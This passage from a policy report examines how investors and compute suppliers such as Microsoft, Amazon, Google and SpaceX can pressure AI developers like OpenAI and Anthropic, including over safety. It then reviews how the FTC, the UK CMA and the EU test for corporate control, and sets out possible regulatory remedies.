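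- In April 2026 the two companies agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models stopped being exclusive.

Microsoft was compensated for much of what it gave up. OpenAI needed its consent to restructure, and the SoftBank deadline made delay worse for OpenAI than for Microsoft. In June 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, which suggests the talks were going badly. The talks ended in October with Microsoft holding about 27 per cent of the business, worth about $135 billion according to People Matters, and OpenAI promising to buy $250 billion of Azure services.

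Even so, OpenAI is much freer than it was in 2023, because no single supplier has the power that Microsoft once had. If Microsoft threatened to withhold compute because it disliked a safety decision, OpenAI could move some of its work to Oracle or Amazon. But OpenAI's agreements with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud total $588 billion, so it has far larger bills to consider when deciding whether to slow down.

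### Anthropic keeps its limits on military use

In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that AI companies allow "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to power autonomous weapons.

Semafor reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that an official threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Defense Department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a category for adversaries that might sabotage military systems. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the label would require every government contractor to stop using Claude in any part of its business.

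#### What investors did in private

Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors, half of it in the previous month, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), which cites seven people familiar with the talks, reports that Dario Amodei discussed the company's dispute with the Pentagon with several large investors, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors called people they knew in the administration.

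The investors told Anthropic that they supported it but wanted a solution, and focused on preventing a ban by all Pentagon contractors. Some were annoyed with Amodei for antagonising officials. One person briefed on the talks called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

Amazon had the most leverage because it was a large shareholder in Anthropic, its main training partner and the cloud company through which Claude reached classified users. Amazon is also a major government contractor. Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up at a meeting with Hegseth, according to two people briefed on the meeting (Albergotti, 2026, *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*). There is no evidence that he asked Amodei to give in.

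The smaller investors disagreed with one another. Mathews (2026) interviewed six of them for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap did not agree with Anthropic's position, while Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost money.

#### What suppliers did in public

On 4 March an industry group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI wrote to Hegseth that it was "concerned" about such designations, without naming Anthropic. Two days later Google, Amazon and Microsoft confirmed that they would keep offering Claude for work outside defence, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* notes that they did this through spokespeople and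 that none had issued its own public statement.

These answers were cautious, but they mattered because sales through the three platforms made up almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If the cloud companies had accepted Hegseth's broad reading of the designation, they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Microsoft's lawyers decided that the designation applied only to defence work.

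On 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft (2026) asked the judge in a proposed court brief to suspend the designation for existing contracts. It argued that the department had given itself six months to replace Claude but had given its contractors no time. Microsoft would have had to find and rebuild every military product that used Claude. It also warned that the government had never publicly used this power against an American company, and that other companies might come to see a contract dispute as a threat to their business.

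In the brief, Microsoft also opposed using AI for mass surveillance inside the United States, or in ways that might let autonomous machines "independently start a war". Its position on surveillance matches Anthropic's limit, but its position on weapons is considerably weaker, since a drone that chooses its own targets in an existing war would not violate it. Microsoft wanted the two sides to negotiate and did not ask the government to accept Anthropic's terms.

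#### Why the investors had so little effect

Anthropic kept both limits. A federal court in California found that one designation the government made in response was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while a federal appeals court upheld another made under a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

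Anthropic could afford to refuse because the Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1 per cent of its annual revenue, and it had just raised $30 billion. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store during the dispute. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, although nobody could have counted on that in March.

Some of the investors also saw that pressure could backfire. They told Reuters that Amodei could not appear to give in without alienating employees and the customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance. In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI's staff had wanted the same outcome, but an investor who wanted Anthropic to compromise would have faced opposition from its staff.

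Anthropic's investors were also unrepresentative of investors in general. One of them told Mathews about a dinner in 2023 at which Amodei became visibly upset while talking about the dangers of AI. This impressed the investor, who thought that untrustworthy models would never succeed. People who bought shares after hearing Amodei talk this way were less likely to object when he acted on his fears. Since the listing, anyone can buy the shares, so this protection may weaken.

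The case does not show what would happen if a supplier itself wanted Anthropic to drop a limit on Claude's use. Amazon wanted the dispute to end, but no source reports that it cared whether Claude could guide weapons.

### Amazon's security concerns

Three months later, Jassy was reportedly more willing to speak to the government about Anthropic. He was among those who raised security concerns before the June order that blocked foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's newest models.

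Amazon might have been worried about the models themselves, which it hosts for its own customers. It also competes with them, but commercial rivalry is a weak explanation because a ban that removed popular products from its cloud would have cost it fees. Amazon did not need to persuade Anthropic of its concerns, because the government could give the order. Shareholder agreements and supply contracts would not show this route of influence.

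The evidence comes from one anonymous source. Others had also raised concerns, and the administration had been in conflict with Anthropic for months, so it might have acted even if Amazon had said nothing.

### Whether SpaceX can take back its chips over Claude's conduct

In May 2026 Anthropic badly needed compute. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that the company had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter they grew at an 80-fold annual rate. SpaceX offered it more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month, at the Colossus 1 data centre.

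Musk wrote on X that he had spent a lot of time the week before with senior people at Anthropic to find out how they made sure Claude was good for humanity. He was impressed, and agreed to the lease partly because his own AI company had already moved its training to another site. He added that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm.

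Fortune (2026) said such a right would be a powerful leash if SpaceX could enforce it. But the announcement of the deal did not mention one, and Euronews (2026) found no confirmation that the contract contained one.

The contract is not public. In May SEC staff asked SpaceX why it had not filed the agreement, and SpaceX replied that the rules did not require it to. The published summaries contain no clause about Claude's behaviour. Cape Fear Advisors compared SpaceX's filings from June with Anthropic's from October, and both describe only the 90-day exit available to either side. SpaceX told the SEC that a party could use it "without adverse contractual consequences".

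SpaceX therefore hardly needs a conduct clause. From early 2027 it can give notice because it dislikes something Claude did, wants the chips for its own models, or for no reason. Musk has said he kept the term short because SpaceX might want the chips for its own models, writing that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*).

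A conduct clause would matter only while neither side can cancel, or if it let SpaceX cut off Anthropic without 90 days' notice. Anthropic would also have taken a serious legal risk by leaving such a clause out of its prospectus. Probably no such clause exists beyond the general acceptable-use rules that cloud companies impose on every customer.

Even those general rules let a cloud company cut off a customer. In January 2021 Amazon suspended Parler, a social network, from its cloud service for failing to remove violent posts, and the site was largely offline for about a month. Anthropic is a far more valuable customer and has several other suppliers, but the example shows how quickly a cloud company can act when it decides a customer has broken its rules.

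If Anthropic lost the SpaceX capacity in spring 2027, much of the capacity that might replace it would not yet have arrived. Cape Fear Advisors found that either side could end the agreements before much of that replacement capacity arrives. The first gigawatt of AMD chips should arrive in the first half of 2027, and about 400 megawatts from the data-centre company TeraWulf should start to arrive late in the year.

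There is no public sign that any of this has changed how Anthropic trains or restricts Claude. A supplier that earns a third of its revenue from one customer also has a strong reason to avoid looking closely for harm to humanity.

### Pressure that leaves no record

Most of these accounts became public by accident or through a dispute. Nadella testified about his 24-hour plan two and a half years after he made it, and only because Musk had sued. The India test became public because a former employee spoke to a newspaper, and Microsoft at first denied it. Without the lawsuit and the former employee's account, the second case would be missing from the table and the first would rest mainly on press reports.

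Successful pressure is also harder to see than failed pressure. Suppose suppliers press a developer ten times in a year. It gives in quietly eight times and refuses twice, and both refusals lead to a public quarrel. An outsider then knows only about the two refusals, even though the developer usually gave in.

Investors may also stay silent on purpose. When Albergotti asked Anthropic's investors why they had not defended it against the Pentagon, one thought that speaking up might make matters worse, and another said that Anthropic had asked for silence. Some of these investors were calling officials, so public silence is not good evidence that an investor doesn't care. An investor who was urging Amodei to give in could have been just as quiet in public.

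FTC staff found that some partnerships include consultation rights, which provide for private conversations. The staff combined or anonymised much of what they published to protect trade secrets, so readers cannot tell exactly which company had which rights or whether it used them.

Public evidence can also overstate the influence of investors and suppliers. Musk's posts made a supplier's power over Claude look greater than it does in the filings, and Musk's lawyers had a strong incentive to present Microsoft as the force behind OpenAI. Journalists are more likely to write about a supplier's possible control over a developer than about an ordinary lease.

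The missing evidence matters less when the developer's decision is public. Anthropic kept its two limits on military use, so any private pressure to drop them failed. The missing evidence matters most for decisions that outsiders cannot see, such as how long to test a model or how many chips to give to safety research. No public account describes an investor or supplier asking a developer to cut either, and no investor is known to have objected to OpenAI's pauses in 2026.

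## How competition authorities test for control, and what they could change

Competition authorities can order companies to hand over contracts, strategy papers and emails, so they can see some of the private pressure that outsiders miss. Authorities in the United States, the UK and the EU have examined whether partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers harmed competition, but they did not set out to study safety.

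### What the FTC asked for

The FTC studied these partnerships using a power that lets it demand written answers from companies without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The five companies supplied information until September 2024. Publicly reported investment in the three partnerships totaled about $24.3 billion. Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic.

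The FTC asked for the agreements and the reasons behind them, analyses of their effect on competition, and anything the companies had told other governments. It also asked questions close to those a safety regulator would ask about how the partnerships worked in practice, including decisions about new product releases, oversight rights and the topics of regular meetings.

FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and that at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The cloud companies had used these rights to varying degrees. One person also sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years.

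One contract term effectively stopped a developer from launching a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. The cloud company presumably wanted to avoid losing customers, but a cautious developer might prefer to start with a small launch on its own service, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model quickly. Under this term, the developer would first have to negotiate an exception.

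The internal documents also suggest that several cloud companies saw their investments as linked to the developers' spending commitments, although at least one had publicly claimed that the two were separate deals. One listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. One also reasoned that it had little to lose, because it could resell or use any infrastructure it built for the developer. This is good evidence that a supplier thought it had a strong outside option, but it dates from 2024 or earlier, when the data centres were much smaller.

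Cloud companies also learned a great deal from their partners. One received weekly revenue figures, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. In at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other, and a respondent called this "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. If a developer decided a model was too dangerous to sell, a cloud company that had learned the developer's methods might be able to build a similar one.

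### Holyoak's objections

Two FTC commissioners supported only part of the staff report. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025), which Andrew Ferguson joined, welcomed the description of the partnerships but dissented from the section on their possible effects on competition, which covered access to chips and staff, switching costs and sensitive information. Holyoak noted that some of the analysis relied on public reporting and that the study covered only a few deals. She also thought the FTC should act cautiously because its enforcement affects companies' incentives to innovate. Ferguson became FTC chairman three days later, so these objections mattered more than a minority's usually do.

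Holyoak did not address the disputed section point by point, so her disagreement is hard to assess. She was more specific about future work. She suggested examining whether agreements between cloud companies and developers might contain terms or design requirements that change consumer products in ways that restrict free speech. A clause that made a developer loosen its model's safeguards would work in the same way, so an agency could look for both with a single set of document requests.

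### Material influence and decisive influence

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recognises three levels of control, which it explains in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), its decision on whether it could review that partnership. A company that already has some influence can trigger a review by moving up a level. EU merger law has a single threshold, decisive influence.

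| Level of control | What the acquirer can do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Material influence (UK) | Affect the company's policy without being able to decide it | A lender whose threat to withdraw a loan makes managers drop a plan |
| De facto control (UK) | Decide policy in practice, without a majority of the votes | A 40 per cent shareholder who wins every vote because the others stay away |
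| Controlling interest (UK) | Decide policy by right | A majority shareholder |
| Decisive influence (EU) | Decide or block strategic decisions | A half-owner who can veto the budget and the business plan |

Material influence is the easiest to establish and includes some of what this report calls leverage. The CMA looks at supply contracts and loans as well as votes and board seats. Supplying compute can count if the developer depends on the supplier so heavily that the supplier can affect the developer's commercial policy. The CMA may also consider whether a company avoids certain strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with an investor.

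The EU's Merger Regulation defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence through rights, contracts or any other means, so an investor can have control without ever using it. Under the European Commission's guidance, economic dependence can amount to control in exceptional circumstances, for example when very important long-term supply contracts or supplier credit are combined with structural links such as shares. Anthropic has all of these ties, but with several companies, and none of those companies is known to be able to block its strategic decisions.

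The Commission also considered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control on a lasting basis, so the Commission could not review the partnership as a merger. US authorities, by contrast, can challenge the purchase of even a minority stake if it may substantially lessen competition.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

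The CMA opened its investigation of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, after Sam Altman's dismissal and return. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. That admission had little legal effect, because the CMA normally has only four months to act after a deal becomes known. The CMA had seen no reason to investigate in 2019 because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK. By December 2023, it could review the partnership only if Microsoft's influence had since grown into de facto control.

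OpenAI changed its account during the investigation. At first it denied that Microsoft had even material influence. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs", though the CMA removed the details from the published version. OpenAI was renegotiating its contract with Microsoft around that time, so it had an interest in portraying Microsoft as powerful.

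The CMA found that Microsoft's control over compute let it put significant pressure on OpenAI, and that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. In 2023, for example, OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a possible collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA is the only authority to have concluded, after reading both companies' internal papers, that a supplier could use compute to exert "a high degree of influence" over a leading developer.

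The CMA still decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. OpenAI had found new investors, made deals with third parties and developed its models independently. During the 2023 crisis, Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors. The CMA called Microsoft influential but not the driver of events, though it thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support.

The decision also relied on very recent changes. Microsoft had loosened its exclusive right to supply compute only about six weeks earlier, in January 2025. If the CMA had decided in 2024, the case for control would have been stronger. The investigation may have encouraged Microsoft to give up some of its power, since press reports linked its departure from OpenAI's board in July 2024 to scrutiny by competition authorities.

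Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove called the outcome a sign that big technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The CMA's reasoning is detailed enough to explain the outcome without political pressure, but the CMA acknowledged that there is no "bright line" between material influence and control, so another official could have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

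### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) explains that the CMA could not review the deal because Anthropic's UK revenue was under £70 million and the two companies did not together supply 25 per cent of any product or service in the UK. The case is therefore not evidence that Amazon lacked influence. Anthropic is now far larger, but the CMA would probably need a new deal that increased Amazon's influence before it could look again.

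The CMA concluded in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seats. It had a right to consult Anthropic's managers about significant business issues, but other investors with different interests had the same or similar rights. Anthropic also had another major compute supplier and several ways to sell its models.

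The CMA read many internal documents in this case. Most contact between Google and Anthropic was technical, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy. This is the best official evidence that a developer can take a competitor's money and chips and still make its own decisions. But it describes 2024, when Google had far less money at stake. Anthropic's long purchase commitments and Google's revenue-linked funding have since given Google more leverage, while new suppliers have given Anthropic more alternatives.

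The CMA has applied the same tests to smaller deals. According to Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships*, it found that Microsoft's agreements with the French developer Mistral did not make Mistral dependent on Microsoft, but that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection, another developer, largely because Inflection's core team had moved to Microsoft, taking its know-how.

### Would these tests notice influence over safety?

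The CMA's definition of a company's policy includes how it manages its business and sets its strategy. If a cloud company could make a developer release a model early, that would be strong evidence of material influence. The power to cut a safety team's compute could also count, though it is less directly related to the developer's behaviour in the market, the CMA's main focus.

However, the CMA can block or change a merger only if it substantially lessens competition. Suppose a cloud company persuades a developer to cut a model's testing from six weeks to three. Customers get the model sooner and rivals have to respond, so competition may look stronger. If the cloud company instead persuaded two developers to delay their models together, a competition authority might treat the delay as collusion. Authorities could therefore treat pressure for caution more severely than pressure for speed.

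Merger law also requires a deal between companies, so merger authorities could do little about a developer that shortens its tests only because of its bills.

OpenAI told the CMA in 2023 that it alone decides how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. The CMA recorded this claim but published no finding on it. OpenAI later described Microsoft's power differently, so its earlier statement deserves some caution. An authority could check such claims by requesting the relevant emails, and the FTC could probably do so in another study without a new law.

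### Separating cloud and model businesses

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed separating the layers of the AI industry, so that a company renting out compute could not also sell models. Google might then have to choose between its cloud business and DeepMind. Amazon could still host Claude but could not use what it learned from Anthropic to build a competing model.

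Telecoms regulation offers a precedent. In 1980 the US communications regulator required AT&T, then the dominant telephone company, to sell computer services only through a separate subsidiary. Six years later it decided that separation cost too much and replaced it with rules on equal access.

Separation would have drawbacks in AI as well. Google designs its chips and models together, and splitting the teams might make both worse. A ban on owning developers' shares would also remove some of their largest investors. The safety benefit is doubtful, because an independent cloud company would still earn more when developers used more chips, and it might depend even more on a few developers. DeepMind would gain its own board but might also acquire take-or-pay commitments.

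### Equal treatment of customers

US law has barred telephone companies from unreasonable discrimination between similar customers since 1934. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Gail Slater, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI products through prices or access to compute. A similar duty of equal treatment for cloud companies would address this, and would also stop a supplier from moving a developer to the back of the queue for chips after a dispute over a release.

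Compute contracts vary much more than telephone calls, though. A developer that commits to ten years of payments helps fund a data centre, and it would have less reason to commit if customers who made no commitment got the same price. During a shortage, someone also has to decide who goes without. Equal treatment can conflict with safety too, because a supplier might have to serve a careless developer on the same terms as a careful one. Regulators could allow exceptions for safety, but whoever decided when an exception applied would gain the power that the rule was meant to remove.

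### Disclosure of contract terms

Google's consultation rights at Anthropic were in a side letter that the two companies first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon's deal. A law could require developers to report any contract term that gives a supplier or investor a say over testing, releasing or restricting a model.

Companies would object that publishing their contracts would reveal their prices to competitors and might help suppliers keep prices high. A regulator could meet most of this objection by collecting the contracts privately and publishing only the terms about conduct. Anthropic's listing shows that a developer can publish a good deal about its commitments without revealing its chip prices.

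Disclosure is probably the least burdensome of these remedies, but it covers only what people write down. For example, Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff did not depend on any term in the partnership contracts.

### Safety duties for compute suppliers

Governments could also use suppliers' leverage for public purposes. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues propose that compute suppliers should secure their data centres, keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. Cloud companies could check the identity of anyone who rents a very large number of chips, as banks already have to do with their customers.

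A supplier can often recognise a large training run, but inference is harder to monitor. A developer that used inference to generate its training data could spread the work among several suppliers, and each might see only ordinary use.

Confidentiality is another problem, because a supplier that inspected its customers' work closely enough to judge its dangers would see their secrets and their users' data. Amazon and Google also compete with Anthropic, and they would have far more power over it if they could decide that Claude was unsafe and switch it off. It would be safer for a public authority to make the decision and require suppliers only to carry it out. Even then, a developer with its own data centres or with suppliers abroad could escape some of the pressure.

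A government that orders a pause could also suspend the developer's minimum payments. Suspending Anthropic's minimums for three months would cost Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $8.5 billion in total at the average rate, less whatever they earned by renting the chips to others. Lenders would probably charge more to finance new data centres because of that risk. But without such a rule, a developer has a strong financial reason to resist the order.

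### What authorities have adopted by late 2026

The reviews of the Microsoft, Amazon and Google partnerships ended without any authority ordering the companies to change them. No competition authority is known to have separated a cloud company from its model business or required compute suppliers to treat customers equally under telecoms-style rules.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large models capable of helping with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions in January 2025.

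The EU has gone further in making it easier to switch suppliers. Its Data Act, adopted in 2023, phases out the fees that cloud companies charge customers for moving their data elsewhere, with a full ban due in January 2027. FTC staff had identified these fees as a possible obstacle for developers. But the law allows suppliers to charge for ending a contract early, so it would do little for a developer with tens of billions of dollars in minimum payments.

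Competition authorities are now looking at other parts of the industry. Bologa reports that the US Justice Department is inquiring into Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face and that the FTC is reportedly investigating the chip designer Arm. Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million, while the Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of revenue in the EU. The EU's highest court is due to rule in December on the Commission's review of Nvidia's purchase of another small company. If Nvidia wins, suppliers may find it easier to buy promising young AI companies without a Commission review.

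Authorities have also begun to examine safety directly. An FTC official confirmed in September that the agency was investigating AI companies and METR, a research group that tests AI models, over the potential dangers of their technology (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026). The FTC has broad authority over unfair and deceptive practices, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety* (2026), so it could perhaps act against a developer that promised careful testing and then cut it to save money, whether or not an investor had asked for the cut. In the EU, Anthropic and OpenAI are expected to face investigations over incidents in the summer, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026). The FTC has not disclosed the scope of its investigation, so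 it is unclear whether it will ask about the developers' suppliers and investors.
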